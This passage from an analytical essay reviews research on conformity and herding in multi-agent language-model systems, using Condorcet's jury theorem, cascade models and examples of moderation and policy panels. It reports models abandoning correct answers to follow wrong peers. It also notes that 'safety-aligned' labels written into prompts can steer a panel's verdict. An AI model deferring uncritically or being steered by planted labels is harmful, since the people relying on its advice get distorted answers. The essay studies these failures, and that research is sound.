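| Beneficial revision: wrong answers corrected | 32.7% | 51.5% (all right) |

In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, Qu and colleagues found that unanimous wrong peers raised harmful revision, where a model abandons a right answer for a wrong one, by 47.3 percentage points. Unanimous right peers raised beneficial revision, where a model corrects a wrong answer, by only 18.8 points. Qu and colleagues caution that the two effects are measured on different questions, because a model can only correct answers it first got wrong. Those questions are probably harder, which may limit how much any peer can help.

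The choice of baseline also widens the contrast. In the mixed condition, the right answer already had more support than any other, which would tend to preserve right answers and fix wrong ones. The rates under unanimous peers, 62.9 and 51.5 per cent, are much closer together than the two increases.

Another result avoids the problem of difficulty because it covers only questions the models had first got wrong. When all the peers gave the same wrong answer, the models switched to it in 56.8 per cent of these cases. When all the peers were right, the models switched to the right answer in 52.7 per cent, counting trials with and without a titled peer. The figure for wrong peers is, if anything, too low, because the scripted answer was sometimes the one the model had already given. So on these questions, the models followed wrong peers about as often as right ones.

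Following a mistaken group is excusable when a model doesn't know the answer. It is harder to excuse when the model's first answer was correct, yet the models gave up correct answers at least as readily. On Kelly's view, good evidence should have made them somewhat less likely to follow a mistaken group, but there is little sign that it did. However, the comparison pools four very different models, and a correct first answer may have been a lucky guess.

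No one could have told from a model's stated confidence whether its peers were misleading or correcting it. On a ten-point scale, confidence fell by an average of 0.46 when unanimous peers misled a model and by 0.45 when they corrected it. Titles such as "team leader" did not help the models find the right answer. In one test, peers with titles backed one answer and peers without titles backed another. As the number of titled peers rose from one to five, the models moved to the titled peers' answer more often, by about 30 percentage points when it was right and 28 when it was wrong. Each additional titled peer also meant one fewer peer on the other side, so titles alone cannot explain the rise.

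### How often the group can be wrong

These rates give a rough estimate of when it helps to show an agent a unanimous group. Let *a* be the share of questions the agent gets right alone, and *w* the share on which the unanimous peers are wrong. *H* and *B* are the rates of harmful and beneficial revision.

- Answers gained: (1 − a) × (1 − w) × B
- Answers lost: a × w × H

The two are equal when

w = (1 − a)B ÷ [(1 − a)B + aH]

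For an agent that is right 70 per cent of the time, this gives (0.3 × 0.515) ÷ (0.3 × 0.515 + 0.7 × 0.629), or about 0.26, so unanimous peers help it only if they are wrong less than about 26 per cent of the time. For an agent that is right 90 per cent of the time, the limit is about 8 per cent.

The calculation assumes that the measured rates apply to the agent and the questions at hand. It also assumes that an agent stays right if it starts out right and all its peers are right, and stays wrong if it starts out wrong and all its peers are wrong. Finally, it assumes that the peers are equally likely to be wrong whether or not the agent knows the answer. This last assumption matters little, because the limit would stay between 25 and 30 per cent even if the peers' errors fell entirely on questions that the agent knew, or entirely on questions that it did not.

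An agent that always adopted the group's answer would break even at 30 per cent, because it would then be exactly as accurate as the group. The models' greater readiness to be misled therefore costs only about four points, which is less alarming than the paper's title suggests. The average hides large differences, however:

| Model | Correct answers lost to wrong peers | Wrong answers corrected by right peers | Break-even group error |
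|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 95.5% | 98.2% | 31% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.6% | 59.0% | 24% |
| Mistral 7B | 61.3% | 39.9% | 22% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 18.4% | 5.0% | 10% |
| All four | 62.9% | 51.5% | 26% |

The last column applies the formula to each model, assuming that it is right 70 per cent of the time on its own. Qwen2.5 scores best because it hardly used its own judgement. Gemma 2 rarely conformed, but it also accepted only one correction in twenty. A low conformity rate is therefore poor evidence that a model follows its peers when it should.

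The break-even also depends heavily on whether the peers answered independently. Suppose that the agent and its six peers are each right 70 per cent of the time on yes-or-no questions, and that the average rates apply here too. When six independent peers all agree, they are wrong less than 1 per cent of the time, so seeing their answer would raise the agent's accuracy from 70 to about 85 per cent. The agent would still be following them too little, since it would be right more than 99 per cent of the time if it always adopted their answer. If five of the peers copied the first, the group is wrong 30 per cent of the time, and seeing its answer would lower the agent's accuracy to about 68 per cent.

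Telling the models to think more carefully made them harder to sway in either direction, but not noticeably better at choosing whom to follow. When Qu and colleagues had them reason step by step, harmful revision under unanimous wrong peers fell from 63.9 to 36.5 per cent, but beneficial revision under unanimous right peers also fell, from 52.7 to 32.5 per cent. A final instruction to reflect on the whole conversation brought the two rates to 41.2 and 33.4 per cent. For an agent that is right 70 per cent of the time, the break-even moves from 26 to 28 per cent with step-by-step reasoning and stays at 26 per cent with reflection.

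### Whose group the peers belong to

A label that carries no information about accuracy should not affect how far an agent defers, but labels did affect the twelve models that Soffer and colleagues tested in September 2026. The nine tasks included a text version of Asch's lines, school and college science questions, and logic puzzles. The models adopted the answer of unlabelled peers in 13.3 per cent of trials, compared with 16.7 per cent when the peers were labelled as members of the model's own group and 7.6 per cent when they were labelled as members of another group. These figures are averages over three ways of defining the groups: by arbitrary colour, by whether members were AI or human, and by model family.

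People show the same pattern much more strongly. Soffer and colleagues cite a 1990 experiment by Dominic Abrams and others in which conformity rose from 32 to 58 per cent when the majority came from the subject's own group and fell to 8 per cent when it came from another group.

An agent could reasonably give outsiders' opinions somewhat less weight. A model's family may be evidence of its ability, and under Elga's rule you should defer to advisers in proportion to how often you expect them to be right. But the colours, which are unrelated to ability, produced the widest gap of the three. The models that resisted Group Green therefore got the right answer for a bad reason. They would presumably have resisted Green just as much if it had been right, though the experiment did not test that.

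When one of the seven peers gave the right answer but belonged to the other group, conformity to the model's own group rose from 16.7 to 21.4 per cent. This rise would be justified only by treating an outsider's support for an answer as evidence against that answer, not merely by ignoring outsiders. The effect disappeared when the models reasoned before answering.

An unlabelled ally made no clear difference on average (14.1 per cent against 13.3), whereas a single ally led most of Asch's subjects to stop following the majority. There is some justification for the models' response, because one ally among seven peers still leaves six on the other side. If all seven judged independently, an agent that is right 80 per cent of the time would face odds of 17 to 1 against it. Asch's subjects reacted to an ally far more than the numbers on each side would justify. The smaller models responded roughly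 in line with those numbers, and mostly kept to the wrong answer until the allies were close to a majority. Models with 27 billion parameters or more gave the wrong answer steadily less often as allies were added, from 7.1 per cent with none to 1.3 per cent with three.

Claims of good character had a larger effect than group membership. Soffer and colleagues labelled some peers "safety-aligned" or "safety-audited", though neither label has any bearing on whether a peer can solve a logic puzzle. When the prompt did not mention the model's own status, a wrong majority persuaded the models in 19.6 per cent of trials if it had such a label and in 6.2 per cent if it did not. The highest rate in the study, 35.8 per cent, came when the model and the wrong majority both had the label and a lone correct peer did not. Anyone who can write the labels in a panel's prompts could use them to steer its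 verdict.

Soffer and colleagues found that telling models to reason step by step halved their conformity to unlabelled peers and shrank most of the differences between groups. But the study counted only questions that a model had answered correctly on its own, and the majority was always wrong, so every refusal to follow it looked like a success. The results from Qu and colleagues suggest that the same instruction would also have led models to reject some useful corrections.

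### How much this adds to the worry

The second part of the worry is that agents' tendency to conform does not depend on whether the group is right. The evidence for this is fairly strong for small and mid-sized open-weight models that answer without reasoning first. Right and wrong majorities persuade these models at similar rates, and labels that carry no information change how they respond.

Agents show signs of a crude sense of when others may know better, so it would be too strong to claim that they ignore reliability altogether. Each model that Soffer and colleagues tested tended to conform most on the tasks that the other models found hardest, which is where a sensible agent would expect to need help. The agents in BenchForm also followed a wrong majority somewhat more often on average when the same peers had been right in earlier rounds.

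Neither Qu nor Soffer told the models whether the peers had worked separately or copied one another. In the opening example, the choice between switching and keeping the original answer depended on this. Hu and Qu suggest that small models treat a repeated line as new evidence, so these models may also count copies as separate judgements. The newest and largest models may do better, but most of them reason before they answer, so these experiments are a weak guide to their behaviour.

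## How individual deference distorts what a group decides

Group members who defer to one another tend to make the same mistakes, which a vote cannot correct. Voting therefore cannot be relied on to limit the harm from agents that follow wrong peers about as readily as right ones. How much the group loses depends on whether members all vote once, choose in turn, or keep revising their answers until the answers stop changing.

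### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785, the French mathematician and philosopher Condorcet worked out how likely a majority is to be right. His theorem covers an odd number of voters, N, who choose between two answers, one of them correct. Each voter is right with probability p. Grofman, Owen and Feld (1983), in *Thirteen Theorems in Search of the Truth*, write the chance of a correct majority as a sum that runs from h = (N + 1)/2 to h = N:

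P = Σ C(N, h) × pʰ × (1 − p)ᴺ⁻ʰ

C(N, h) is the number of ways to choose h voters out of N, so each term is the chance that exactly h voters are right. For nine voters who are each right 70 per cent of the time, the terms for five to nine correct votes add up to about 90 per cent, which is the chance that the majority is right. That chance is 78 per cent with three such voters and 98 per cent with twenty-five.

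The theorem assumes that voters are competent and independent. Competence means that each voter is more likely to be right than wrong. Nine independent voters who are each right only 40 per cent of the time reach a correct majority 27 per cent of the time, and adding more such voters lowers that figure. Independence means that, given the truth, one voter's error does not make another's more likely. If the first of nine voters is right 70 per cent of the time and the other eight copy that vote, the majority is also right 70 per cent of the time.

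### When members copy some of the time

Most agents copy some answers and not others. Grofman and colleagues include a theorem by Owen about groups in which each member sometimes copies an opinion leader and otherwise decides independently, with the same chance of being right as the leader. In their example, members copy the leader 20 per cent of the time and are right 60 per cent of the time when they decide for themselves. Even this much copying makes the majority in a large group no more reliable than the leader alone.

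For members who are right 70 per cent of the time, the same model gives these chances of a correct majority:

| Chance that each member copies the leader | Panel of 9 | Panel of 101 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | over 99.9% |
| 20% | 83% | 96% |
| 40% | 76% | 71% |
| 100% | 70% | 70% |

With 40 per cent copying, the larger panel does worse than the smaller one. When the leader is wrong, another member votes correctly only if it votes independently (60 per cent) and gets the answer right (70 per cent), which happens 42 per cent of the time. Because this is less than half, a larger panel is more likely to repeat the leader's mistake. With 20 per cent copying, the figure is 56 per cent, and a large panel can usually outvote a mistaken leader. The threshold for these members is about 29 per cent copying, where (1 − α)p equals one half.

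Copying also makes a unanimous vote weaker evidence that the group is right, as in the earlier example of the six peers. When all nine members agree, the odds that they are right fall from about 2,000 to 1 without copying to about 37 to 1 with 40 per cent copying.

Following opinion leaders can also make a majority more reliable, as David Estlund showed in 1994, according to Pivato's *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters* (2017). For example, a panel might have one member who is right 90 per cent of the time and eight who are right 55 per cent of the time. If they vote independently, the majority is right about 71 per cent of the time. The eight would do better to copy the most reliable member, though it is hard to know which member that is.

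Grofman and colleagues describe a way to identify the most accurate voters without knowing the correct answers, by counting how often each voter agrees with the majority. If the votes are independent, the voters who agree with the majority most often are also the most accurate. But on a panel that conforms, a member can score well just by copying the others. A designer who used this method to decide whose vote should count for more would tend to reward deference.

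### Errors with a common cause

Votes can be correlated in more complicated ways than through one leader. Let ρ be the average correlation between two voters' being right. The share of correct votes then varies from one question to the next with a variance of

p(1 − p) × [1 + (N − 1)ρ] ÷ N

When the correlation between votes, ρ, is zero, the variance of the share of correct votes shrinks towards zero as the group grows. In a large group, that share is therefore close to p, each voter's chance of being right, and the majority is almost always right. When ρ is 0.2, the variance never falls below a fifth of a single voter's. By this measure, nine voters are worth about three and a half independent ones, and a group of any size is worth no more than five.

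A large group can still vote reliably when its members' votes are slightly correlated. According to Pivato, Ladha's *The Condorcet Jury Theorem, Free Speech and Correlated Votes* (working paper 1991, journal article 1992) shows that the majority's chance of being right still approaches certainty as the group grows, if the average covariance between voters is small enough. (Covariance is correlation before any adjustment for how much each vote varies.) Pivato extends this to voters who influence one another through a social network, if the network is not too densely connected. The result also holds after a discussion if no participant has too much influence. These findings offer little reassurance about a small panel in which every agent reads every other agent's answer, because the theorem is about very large groups and the panel is as densely connected as a network can be.

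Secret voting removes only some of the correlation between votes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* warns against assuming that votes are statistically independent just because voters don't influence one another. Voters may read the same misleading witness report, or share concepts and methods that lead them to the same mistake. Agents that all run on one model, the monoculture described earlier, are an extreme case.

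Suppose agents that never communicate are each right 80 per cent of the time on five questions out of six, where the evidence is clear, and 20 per cent of the time on the sixth, where it is misleading. Each agent is then right 70 per cent of the time on average. A panel of nine reaches a correct majority 82 per cent of the time, compared with 90 per cent if each agent had an independent 70 per cent chance of being right on every question. A panel of any size stays below about 83 per cent, because a large panel gets nearly every misleading question wrong. If the four housing agents all rely on the rent figures from the year of the world's fair, adding forty more that use the same figures would hardly help.

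The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes from cases like this that independence and competence are hard to justify together. Independence is plausible if we consider only questions on which all the common influences are the same, but on some of those questions the influences will mislead everyone, so competence fails. Averaging over many kinds of question makes competence plausible, but then the common influences make the votes correlated. The theorem the encyclopedia prefers keeps the claim that larger groups do better and drops the claim that they approach certainty. Under that theorem, even a huge group is only about as reliable as its evidence.

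When members share their sources in discussion, each has more to go on, but their judgements also become more alike. If discussion raised every member's accuracy from 70 to 80 per cent and made them all vote the same way, the panel would be right 80 per cent of the time. That is better than any member alone before the discussion, but worse than the 90 per cent that nine members would reach by majority vote without talking.

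### Cascades

When members choose in turn, a group can settle on a wrong answer even if nobody reasons badly. In an informational cascade, later choosers follow earlier ones, and their own information no longer affects the outcome. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) set out to explain in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* why large populations often converge on the same behaviour, and often on a mistake. Abhijit Banerjee published a closely related model the same year.

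Suppose that agents review a post one after another. Before any review, "remove" and "keep" are equally likely to be correct. Each agent reads a different sample of the account's history, and each sample points to the correct verdict 70 per cent of the time. Each agent also sees the earlier verdicts, but not the evidence behind them.

The first agent has only its own evidence, so it follows it. Say that it votes "remove".

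If the second agent's evidence also points to "remove", it votes the same way. If its evidence points to "keep", the two pieces of evidence cancel out, so it tosses a coin.

Suppose the second agent also votes "remove", but the third agent's evidence points to "keep". The first verdict multiplies the odds in favour of removal by 7/3. The second verdict counts for less because a coin toss may have decided it. The second agent had an 85 per cent chance of voting "remove" if removal was correct and a 65 per cent chance if it was not, so its verdict multiplies the odds by about 1.3. The third agent's own evidence multiplies them by 3/7, which cancels the first verdict. The odds are still about 1.3 to 1 in favour of removal, so the third agent votes "remove" against its own evidence.

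The third agent would have voted "remove" whatever its evidence, so its vote gives the fourth agent no new information. The fourth agent is therefore in the same position, as is every agent after it.

The first two agents are both right 59.5 per cent of the time (0.7 × 0.85) and both wrong 19.5 per cent of the time (0.3 × 0.65). In the remaining 21 per cent of cases they disagree, their verdicts cancel out, and the third agent starts afresh. In the long run, the share of sequences that lock onto the wrong answer is

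0.195 ÷ (0.595 + 0.195) ≈ 0.25

A thousand agents who choose in turn are therefore right about 75 per cent of the time, while nine who vote without seeing one another's votes are right 90 per cent of the time. If agents followed their own evidence instead of tossing a coin when the overall evidence was balanced, the share of wrong cascades would fall to about 16 per cent, still above the nine voters' error rate of 10 per cent.

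Each agent in the sequence makes the best choice it can with what it knows. But this harms later agents and the account owner, because nobody uses the followers' evidence. Even a unanimous tally of a thousand votes would justify only about 75 per cent confidence in the verdict, the same as the first two votes did.

Cascades are fragile because they rest on little evidence. *How Fragile Are Information Cascades?* gives the example of students who must guess whether an urn holds mostly yellow or mostly blue balls. If the first two happen to draw blue from a mostly yellow urn and say "blue", everyone after them says "blue" too. Because the whole cascade depends on those two draws, a little public evidence can overturn it. Bikhchandani and colleagues used this to explain why fads can end suddenly. Requiring one reviewing agent to publish its evidence as well as its verdict might be enough to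 stop a cascade. In laboratory versions of the game, people also break cascades by following their own information when the theory implies that they should copy others.

Language models might do better or worse than these ideal choosers. A second agent that always copied the first would start a cascade immediately, and 30 per cent of sequences would then go wrong. An agent that sometimes ignored its peers would make more mistakes, but would pass on information to later agents. The cascade model also assumes that agents know a later vote may be a copy. As noted earlier, small language models may treat each repetition as fresh evidence, which would make a long run of identical votes harder to break.

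### The Music Lab with language models

In the original Music Lab experiment, published in 2006, Salganik, Dodds and Watts put people into separate online markets, or "worlds", with the same 48 unfamiliar songs. In some worlds, people could see how often others had downloaded each song. The same song could become a hit in one world and fail in another, which suggested that early choices mattered as well as quality.

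In October 2026, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues repeated the design with 13 language models in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*. They generated 48 new songs so that no model could already know which were popular. Each agent received a short description of a person with particular musical tastes. It looked at all 48 titles, chose four, read their lyrics and said which it would recommend.

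For each model, Hashemi and colleagues ran 17 worlds. In one, 1,440 agents could not see one another's choices. In eight "weak influence" worlds, each of 720 agents saw how many recommendations every song had so far, with the songs in random order. In eight "strong influence" worlds, the most recommended songs also came first in the list. Every recommendation raised the count that the next agent saw, so the agents themselves created the majority, whereas researchers had scripted it in most of the conformity experiments described earlier.

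To measure how far the agents moved from their independent choices, Hashemi and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions:

D = Σ s(i) × log[s(i) ÷ s₀(i)]

Here s(i) is song i's share of all recommendations in a world with visible counts, and s₀(i) is its share in the independent world. The sum runs over all 48 songs, and D is zero if each song has the same share in both worlds. On average, the models' divergence was about nine times that of humans under weak influence and four times under strong influence.

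The differences behind those ratios may be smaller than they sound, because this measure grows much faster than the shift in choices. For example, if agents choosing alone split evenly between two songs, a shift to 80–20 gives nearly ten times the divergence of a shift to 60–40, although the first song's share rises only three times as much. So the ratio of nine does not mean models are nine times as likely as people to follow the crowd.

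The results varied widely between models. Under strong influence, GPT-5 diverged about as much as people did, while Gemma 3 4B, a small open-weight model, diverged more than eight times as much. The eight models that answered without reasoning first diverged on average 2.4 times as much as the five reasoning models under weak influence, and 3.2 times as much under strong influence. Across all 13 models, those that scored higher on a general capability index diverged less. The rank correlation was −0.85 under strong influence and −0.55 under weak influence, where it narrowly missed statistical significance.

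Hashemi and colleagues also compared the eight worlds in each condition with one another. These worlds used the same model and songs, so chance must have played a large part in any differences in the songs' final popularity. Under weak influence, all 13 models gave less predictable results than people did. Under strong influence, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were slightly more predictable than people, and the other ten were less predictable. The first 30 agents' choices predicted a song's later popularity better than its appeal in the independent world did for 12 of the 13 models under weak influence and for all of them under strong influence.

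An early mistake matters less if the group later corrects it. Hashemi and colleagues split each sequence of choices in half and compared the ranking of songs in each half with the ranking in the independent world. Among people, the second half was closer to the independent ranking in 15 of 16 worlds. The average rank correlation rose from 0.63 to 0.77 under weak influence and from 0.58 to 0.66 under strong influence. Among the models, the correlation rose in some worlds and fell in others, and the average change under strong influence was close to zero. More capable models strayed less from the independent ranking to begin with, but they did not reliably correct themselves either.

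The comparison with people is loose. People listened to songs, downloaded as many as they liked and, in the weak-influence experiment, saw them in a grid, whereas the agents read lyrics, could consider only four songs and always saw a list. When the researchers let agents consider twelve songs, the effects became smaller but did not disappear. Hashemi and colleagues therefore treat the human figures as a rough benchmark and call for a matching experiment with people. People were also much more drawn than the agents to songs near the top of a list, so some of the apparent human herding under strong influence may have had little to do with popularity, which would make the agents seem less prone to herding by comparison.

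Each population consisted of copies of a single model, and the agents could not exchange reasons. There was no correct answer, so the experiment can show only that agents chose differently than they did alone. A song that becomes popular by luck also does little harm. But the set-up resembles some advisory work. Suppose a city receives 48 submissions about holiday lets, and each agent reads four and marks those that officials should see. If the agents can see one another's marks, even a good submission that no agent happens to open early on may never be read.

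### Groups that settle against their own leaning

In the Music Lab each agent acted once. When agents can keep revising their answers, a group may hold on to a view that most of its members would not choose if opinion were evenly divided. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues studied this in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (May 2026), using groups of fifty agents and pairs of opposing opinions. At each step they picked one agent at random, showed it a list of the other 49 agents' opinions, and asked which it wanted to support. The agent had no memory of its own earlier answers.

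Let m be the balance of opinion in the group, which runs from −1 when everyone supports B, through 0 when opinion is evenly split, to +1 when everyone supports A. De Marzo and colleagues found that one rule fitted the probability of an agent's choosing A for almost all the models and opinions they tried:

P(m) = ½{tanh[β(m + h)] + 1}

The tanh function is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to +1, so P(m) rises from 0 to 1. The number β measures the pull of the majority. The larger it is, the more sharply the agent responds to a change in the balance of opinion. The number h is the agent's own leaning, positive if it favours A and negative if it favours B.

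When β = 2 and h = 0.2, the agent chooses A 69 per cent of the time in an evenly split group. If 95 per cent of the group supports B, the agent chooses A only 6 per cent of the time.

Physicists use the same rule for a simple model of a magnet, in which each atom tends to point the way the others point on average, while an outside field pushes them all in one direction. A large group is in balance when its agents' choices reproduce the opinion that they see:

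m = tanh[β(m + h)]

With β = 2 and h = 0.2, there are two stable solutions. In one, about 99 per cent of the agents support A, and in the other about 94 per cent support B. The group moves towards B if more than about 72 per cent of agents support B at first, and towards A otherwise, even though every agent has the same leaning towards A in both cases.

A strong enough leaning makes the contrary solution disappear. De Marzo and colleagues derive the limit:

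h* = √(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) × artanh √(1 − 1/β)

where artanh is the inverse of tanh. For β = 2, this gives 0.71 − 0.44, or about 0.27. If the leaning is weaker than that, a consensus against it can persist. The last column below translates the limit into how often an agent would choose its favoured option in an evenly split group.

| Pull of the majority (β) | Limit on the leaning (h*) | Choice of the favoured option at an even split |
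|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.14 | 60% |
| 2 | 0.27 | 74% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 93% |

So when β is 3, a group can stay opposed to an option that its members would choose nine times out of ten if the others were evenly split. The opposition can't last if β is 1 or less.

De Marzo and colleagues estimated both numbers for nine models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5 mini and seven open-weight models of 8 to 32 billion parameters. They used 100 pairs of opinions. Most were political, such as "mandatory voting" and "voluntary voting", and a few were harmless, such as "cats" and "dogs". More than 60 per cent of the pairs fell within the limit for Gemma 3 27B, about 60 per cent for Gemini and about 30 per cent for GPT-5 mini. The researchers then tested the formula on 20 pairs for each model. Each group started with 95 per cent of its agents against their leaning, and the formula correctly predicted on which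 pairs the group would stay that way and on which it would return to its leaning.

When groups of Gemma 3 27B agents started evenly split between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification", they consistently moved to self-identification. When 90 per cent of the agents started with biological sex classification, nearly every group stayed with it. On "renewable energy" against "fossil fuels", groups of the same model always ended up choosing renewable energy, whatever positions the agents started with. Llama 3.1 8B returned to its default on the gender question and on others where its leaning was stronger than the majority's pull.

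In the title of their paper, De Marzo and colleagues use "misaligned" to describe a group whose opinion is contrary to the one it would reach from an even split. The word normally describes an AI system that acts against human values or its developers' intentions. By the paper's definition, a group that prefers tea is misaligned if it would otherwise have settled on coffee. The term doesn't indicate which opinion is morally better, and on a political question a model's default may itself be a bias that its developers would like to remove.

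The experiment also does not show that agents abandon their solo judgements, although De Marzo and colleagues argue that agents can be perfectly aligned when tested alone and still go wrong together. They estimated h from answers that agents gave while seeing a list of peers, and an agent might lean differently without one. The prompt also gave agents almost nothing to consider except the opinions and the number of supporters. Five versions of the wording all produced the same S-shaped curve, but some changed β and h enough to move a pair across the limit. The tested groups had at least twenty members, so the formula may be a poor guide to a panel of five, where a few chance changes of mind could end a consensus.

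De Marzo and colleagues found that larger models tended to follow the majority more, which seems to contradict the Music Lab result. One likely reason is that their study switched reasoning off or kept it to a minimum, whereas most of the models that herded least in the Music Lab reasoned before answering. The Music Lab agents also had lyrics to judge, while the agents in De Marzo's study had only a list of opinions. Of the three model families with a larger and a smaller version, only Qwen2.5 showed a pronounced effect of size. A more capable model may be better at using whatever the prompt contains, including the size of a majority when there is little else.

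A minority that never changes its answer can shift a group whose members defer to group opinion, and the group may keep its new position after the minority leaves.

### Why the size of the group matters

Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) measured what agents chose before they had interacted with any peers. Their study, *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, appeared in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences in August. It used a naming game in which two agents, picked at random from a group, each choose one of two words without seeing the other's choice. Both gain 100 points if the words match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent remembers its last five encounters, and nobody tells it how large the group is or asks it to seek group-wide agreement.

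The researchers tested four models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, on eleven pairs of words with social meaning. To simulate large groups, they recorded how likely each model was to choose each word after every possible history of encounters and ran the game using those probabilities. Runs with the live models gave closely matching results.

In groups of 24, the agents' initial preferences poorly predicted what the group would choose. Some groups amplified a preference that their members already had. Others developed a preference that their members did not start with. GPT-4o had no initial preference between "White" and "African", but its groups mostly settled on "African". Sometimes the group reversed its members' preference. Llama agents initially favoured "straight" over "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". The four models started with nearly identical preferences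 on "her" and "his", yet groups of Qwen and Phi agents settled on "her" and groups of GPT-4o and Llama agents on "his".

These reversals are possible because an agent's first choice shows only how it behaves with an empty memory. Once it has a history, it may respond more strongly to a recent match on one word than to a match on the other. Over many encounters, even a small difference in response can outweigh the initial preference. Testing the agent once, on its own, can't detect this difference.

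As groups grew, the outcome became more certain. For GPT-4o, the chance of settling on "African" rose from 60 per cent in groups of three to 72 per cent in groups of ten, 98 per cent in groups of a hundred and practically 100 per cent in groups of a thousand. The size at which the result became certain ranged from two agents to about ten thousand, depending on the model and the words. In Condorcet's theorem, larger groups also become more certain, but of the correct answer. Here neither word was correct, and larger groups settled more reliably on whichever word the model's responses favoured.

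The purpose of the game was to match, so the agents did nothing wrong by converging, and Flint and colleagues make no claim about which outcomes are desirable. As in De Marzo's experiments, "misalignment" means a gap between the group and its own members. All the agents in a group ran on the same model. When the researchers let agents add short explanations for their choices, groups still developed preferences that strengthened with size, but it is not yet clear whether the groups would also reverse them.

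In the Music Lab, by contrast, hundreds of agents running on one model could produce different hits in different worlds. The difference probably lies in how long early choices matter. Music Lab agents acted once, and every recommendation stayed in the count permanently, so an early lead kept attracting support. Agents in the naming game met repeatedly and forgot all but their last five encounters, so in a large group the effect of early chance choices faded and the model's tendencies determined the result. A moderation panel with a permanent tally is closer to the Music Lab, and housing agents that redraft a memo over many rounds are closer to the naming game. Rerunning the moderation panel might expose its error, because the second verdict could differ, but the housing agents might produce the same mistaken memo every time.

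## Policy analysis and ethical judgements, where there may be no answer key

The housing agents' memo was a mistake only if the cap on holiday lets was a bad idea, and people who have all the figures may still disagree about that. An experimenter can count the correct answers that agents give up on a logic puzzle, but when a question has no agreed answer, the claim that conformity distorted the advice has to mean something other than that agents gave up correct answers.

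Most policy questions have factual parts, such as whether a charge on drivers would cut traffic by a fifth. That can be checked once the charge has run for a year. But it is an ethical question whether a cleaner with an old van should pay as much as a lawyer with a new car. Peers can mislead an agent on both questions, but later events will reveal the error only on the factual one.

### Three standards, tried on a congestion charge

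Suppose a city asks a panel of five agents whether to charge drivers for entering the centre on weekdays. Answering independently, three agents recommend the charge and two oppose it. After reading one another's answers, all five recommend it.

One standard is how far the agents depart from their solo judgements. The recommendation is the same, but the vote has gone from 3–2 to 5–0, so the council sees far more agreement than the agents had working alone. This standard requires no opinion about the charge itself, which is probably why most experiments use it.

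It gives a false alarm if the two opponents had a good reason to change their minds. They might have opposed the charge because the buses were full, then learned from another agent that the city had just ordered ninety more. It can also miss a real fault. If all five agents run on one model that gives too little weight to people without cars, they may give the same biased answer before and after they confer.

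Another standard is whether the council lost arguments or options it needed. Suppose one opponent suggested a levy on office parking instead, and the other noted that night-shift hospital staff have no bus home. If the final memo omits both points, the council has lost an option and an argument it needed, even if the charge is a good idea.

But agents are right to drop some arguments, such as a claim that national law forbids such charges, once a peer has shown that parliament repealed the law. A memo can also mislead even if it includes every argument, for instance by putting the one about night-shift staff in an appendix and a unanimous recommendation on the first page. And someone has to decide which arguments the council needed, and people may disagree about that as much as about the charge itself.

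The remaining standard is whether the advice fits the values of the people it serves. Suppose the council won its election on a promise to put low-paid workers' costs ahead of drivers' journey times. If one agent gives the most weight to journey times and the others defer to it, the panel may recommend a flat charge that the council's priorities would rule out.

This standard fails when those people want something unfair. City residents might be happy to put the whole cost on commuters from nearby villages, who have no vote in the city. A panel that objected would count as distorted, because recommending the plan would match the residents' values perfectly. People's values are also hard to infer from their opinion of a policy. Most Stockholm residents opposed a congestion charge before the city tried one in 2006, but after the trial a narrow majority voted to keep it. Their values may have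 stayed the same while they learned what the charge did.

A difference between the agents' group and solo judgements is therefore better treated as a warning than as a harm. It becomes a serious problem if the agents changed their judgements because of their peers' answers, and the council's advice left out an argument it needed or was based on priorities its people reject. Missing arguments are probably the easier of these harms to check, because a researcher can compare the agents' first drafts with the final memo without deciding whether the charge is right.

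### Debates on five contested topics

In *An Empirical Study of Group Conformity in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), Choi, Kim and colleagues ran 2,600 debates on basic income, immigration, the death penalty, elite education and equal pay laws. Some agents argued for a proposal and others against it. After each of three rounds, a GPT-4o agent told to stay neutral named the most persuasive debater. The debaters ran on older models, such as GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Sonnet, and the less capable debaters used smaller or earlier models from the same companies.

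In a test before the debates, the neutral agent already preferred one side on some topics even when the arguments were balanced, and during the debates it leaned against the death penalty. Choi and colleagues therefore gave the advantage to the supporters in one version of each contest and to the opponents in the other. Averaging the two results cancels much of the agent's leaning. The last column below gives the share that each side would get if the neutral agent picked a debater at random.

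| Side with the advantage | Rounds it won | Random choice |
|---|---|---|
| Two against one, all on larger models | 62% | 67% |
| Two against one, all on smaller models | 65% | 67% |
| One more capable against one less capable | 67% | 50% |
| Two more capable against one less capable | 79% | 67% |
| One more capable against two less capable | 62% | 33% |

Choi and colleagues conclude that the neutral agent conforms to the majority, but these figures are weak evidence of that. When the debaters were equally capable, the larger side won slightly less often than it would have if the agent had picked a debater at random and taken that debater's side. The larger side also had more turns to speak, so it could offer more arguments. It won more often when it outnumbered the minority by four or eight to one, but it would also have won more often under random picks.

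The effect of capability is much clearer, since one debater running on a better model usually beat two running on weaker ones. The more capable debater had the advantage whichever side the researchers gave it, so its success depended at least partly on its skill rather than the merits of the proposal. In a policy panel, the strongest model could have the most influence even when it is defending a bad idea.

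Some options may also have been lost during the debates. In one about elite schools, an agent on the larger side first suggested that state schools copy what elite schools do well, but the side's later arguments grew harsher and ended with a call to dismantle the system. Outnumbered or less capable debaters sometimes declared "complete agreement", which the rules allowed as a way to end the debate. Choi and colleagues selected these examples, so they do not show how often this happens.

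### Better at mathematics, further right on politics

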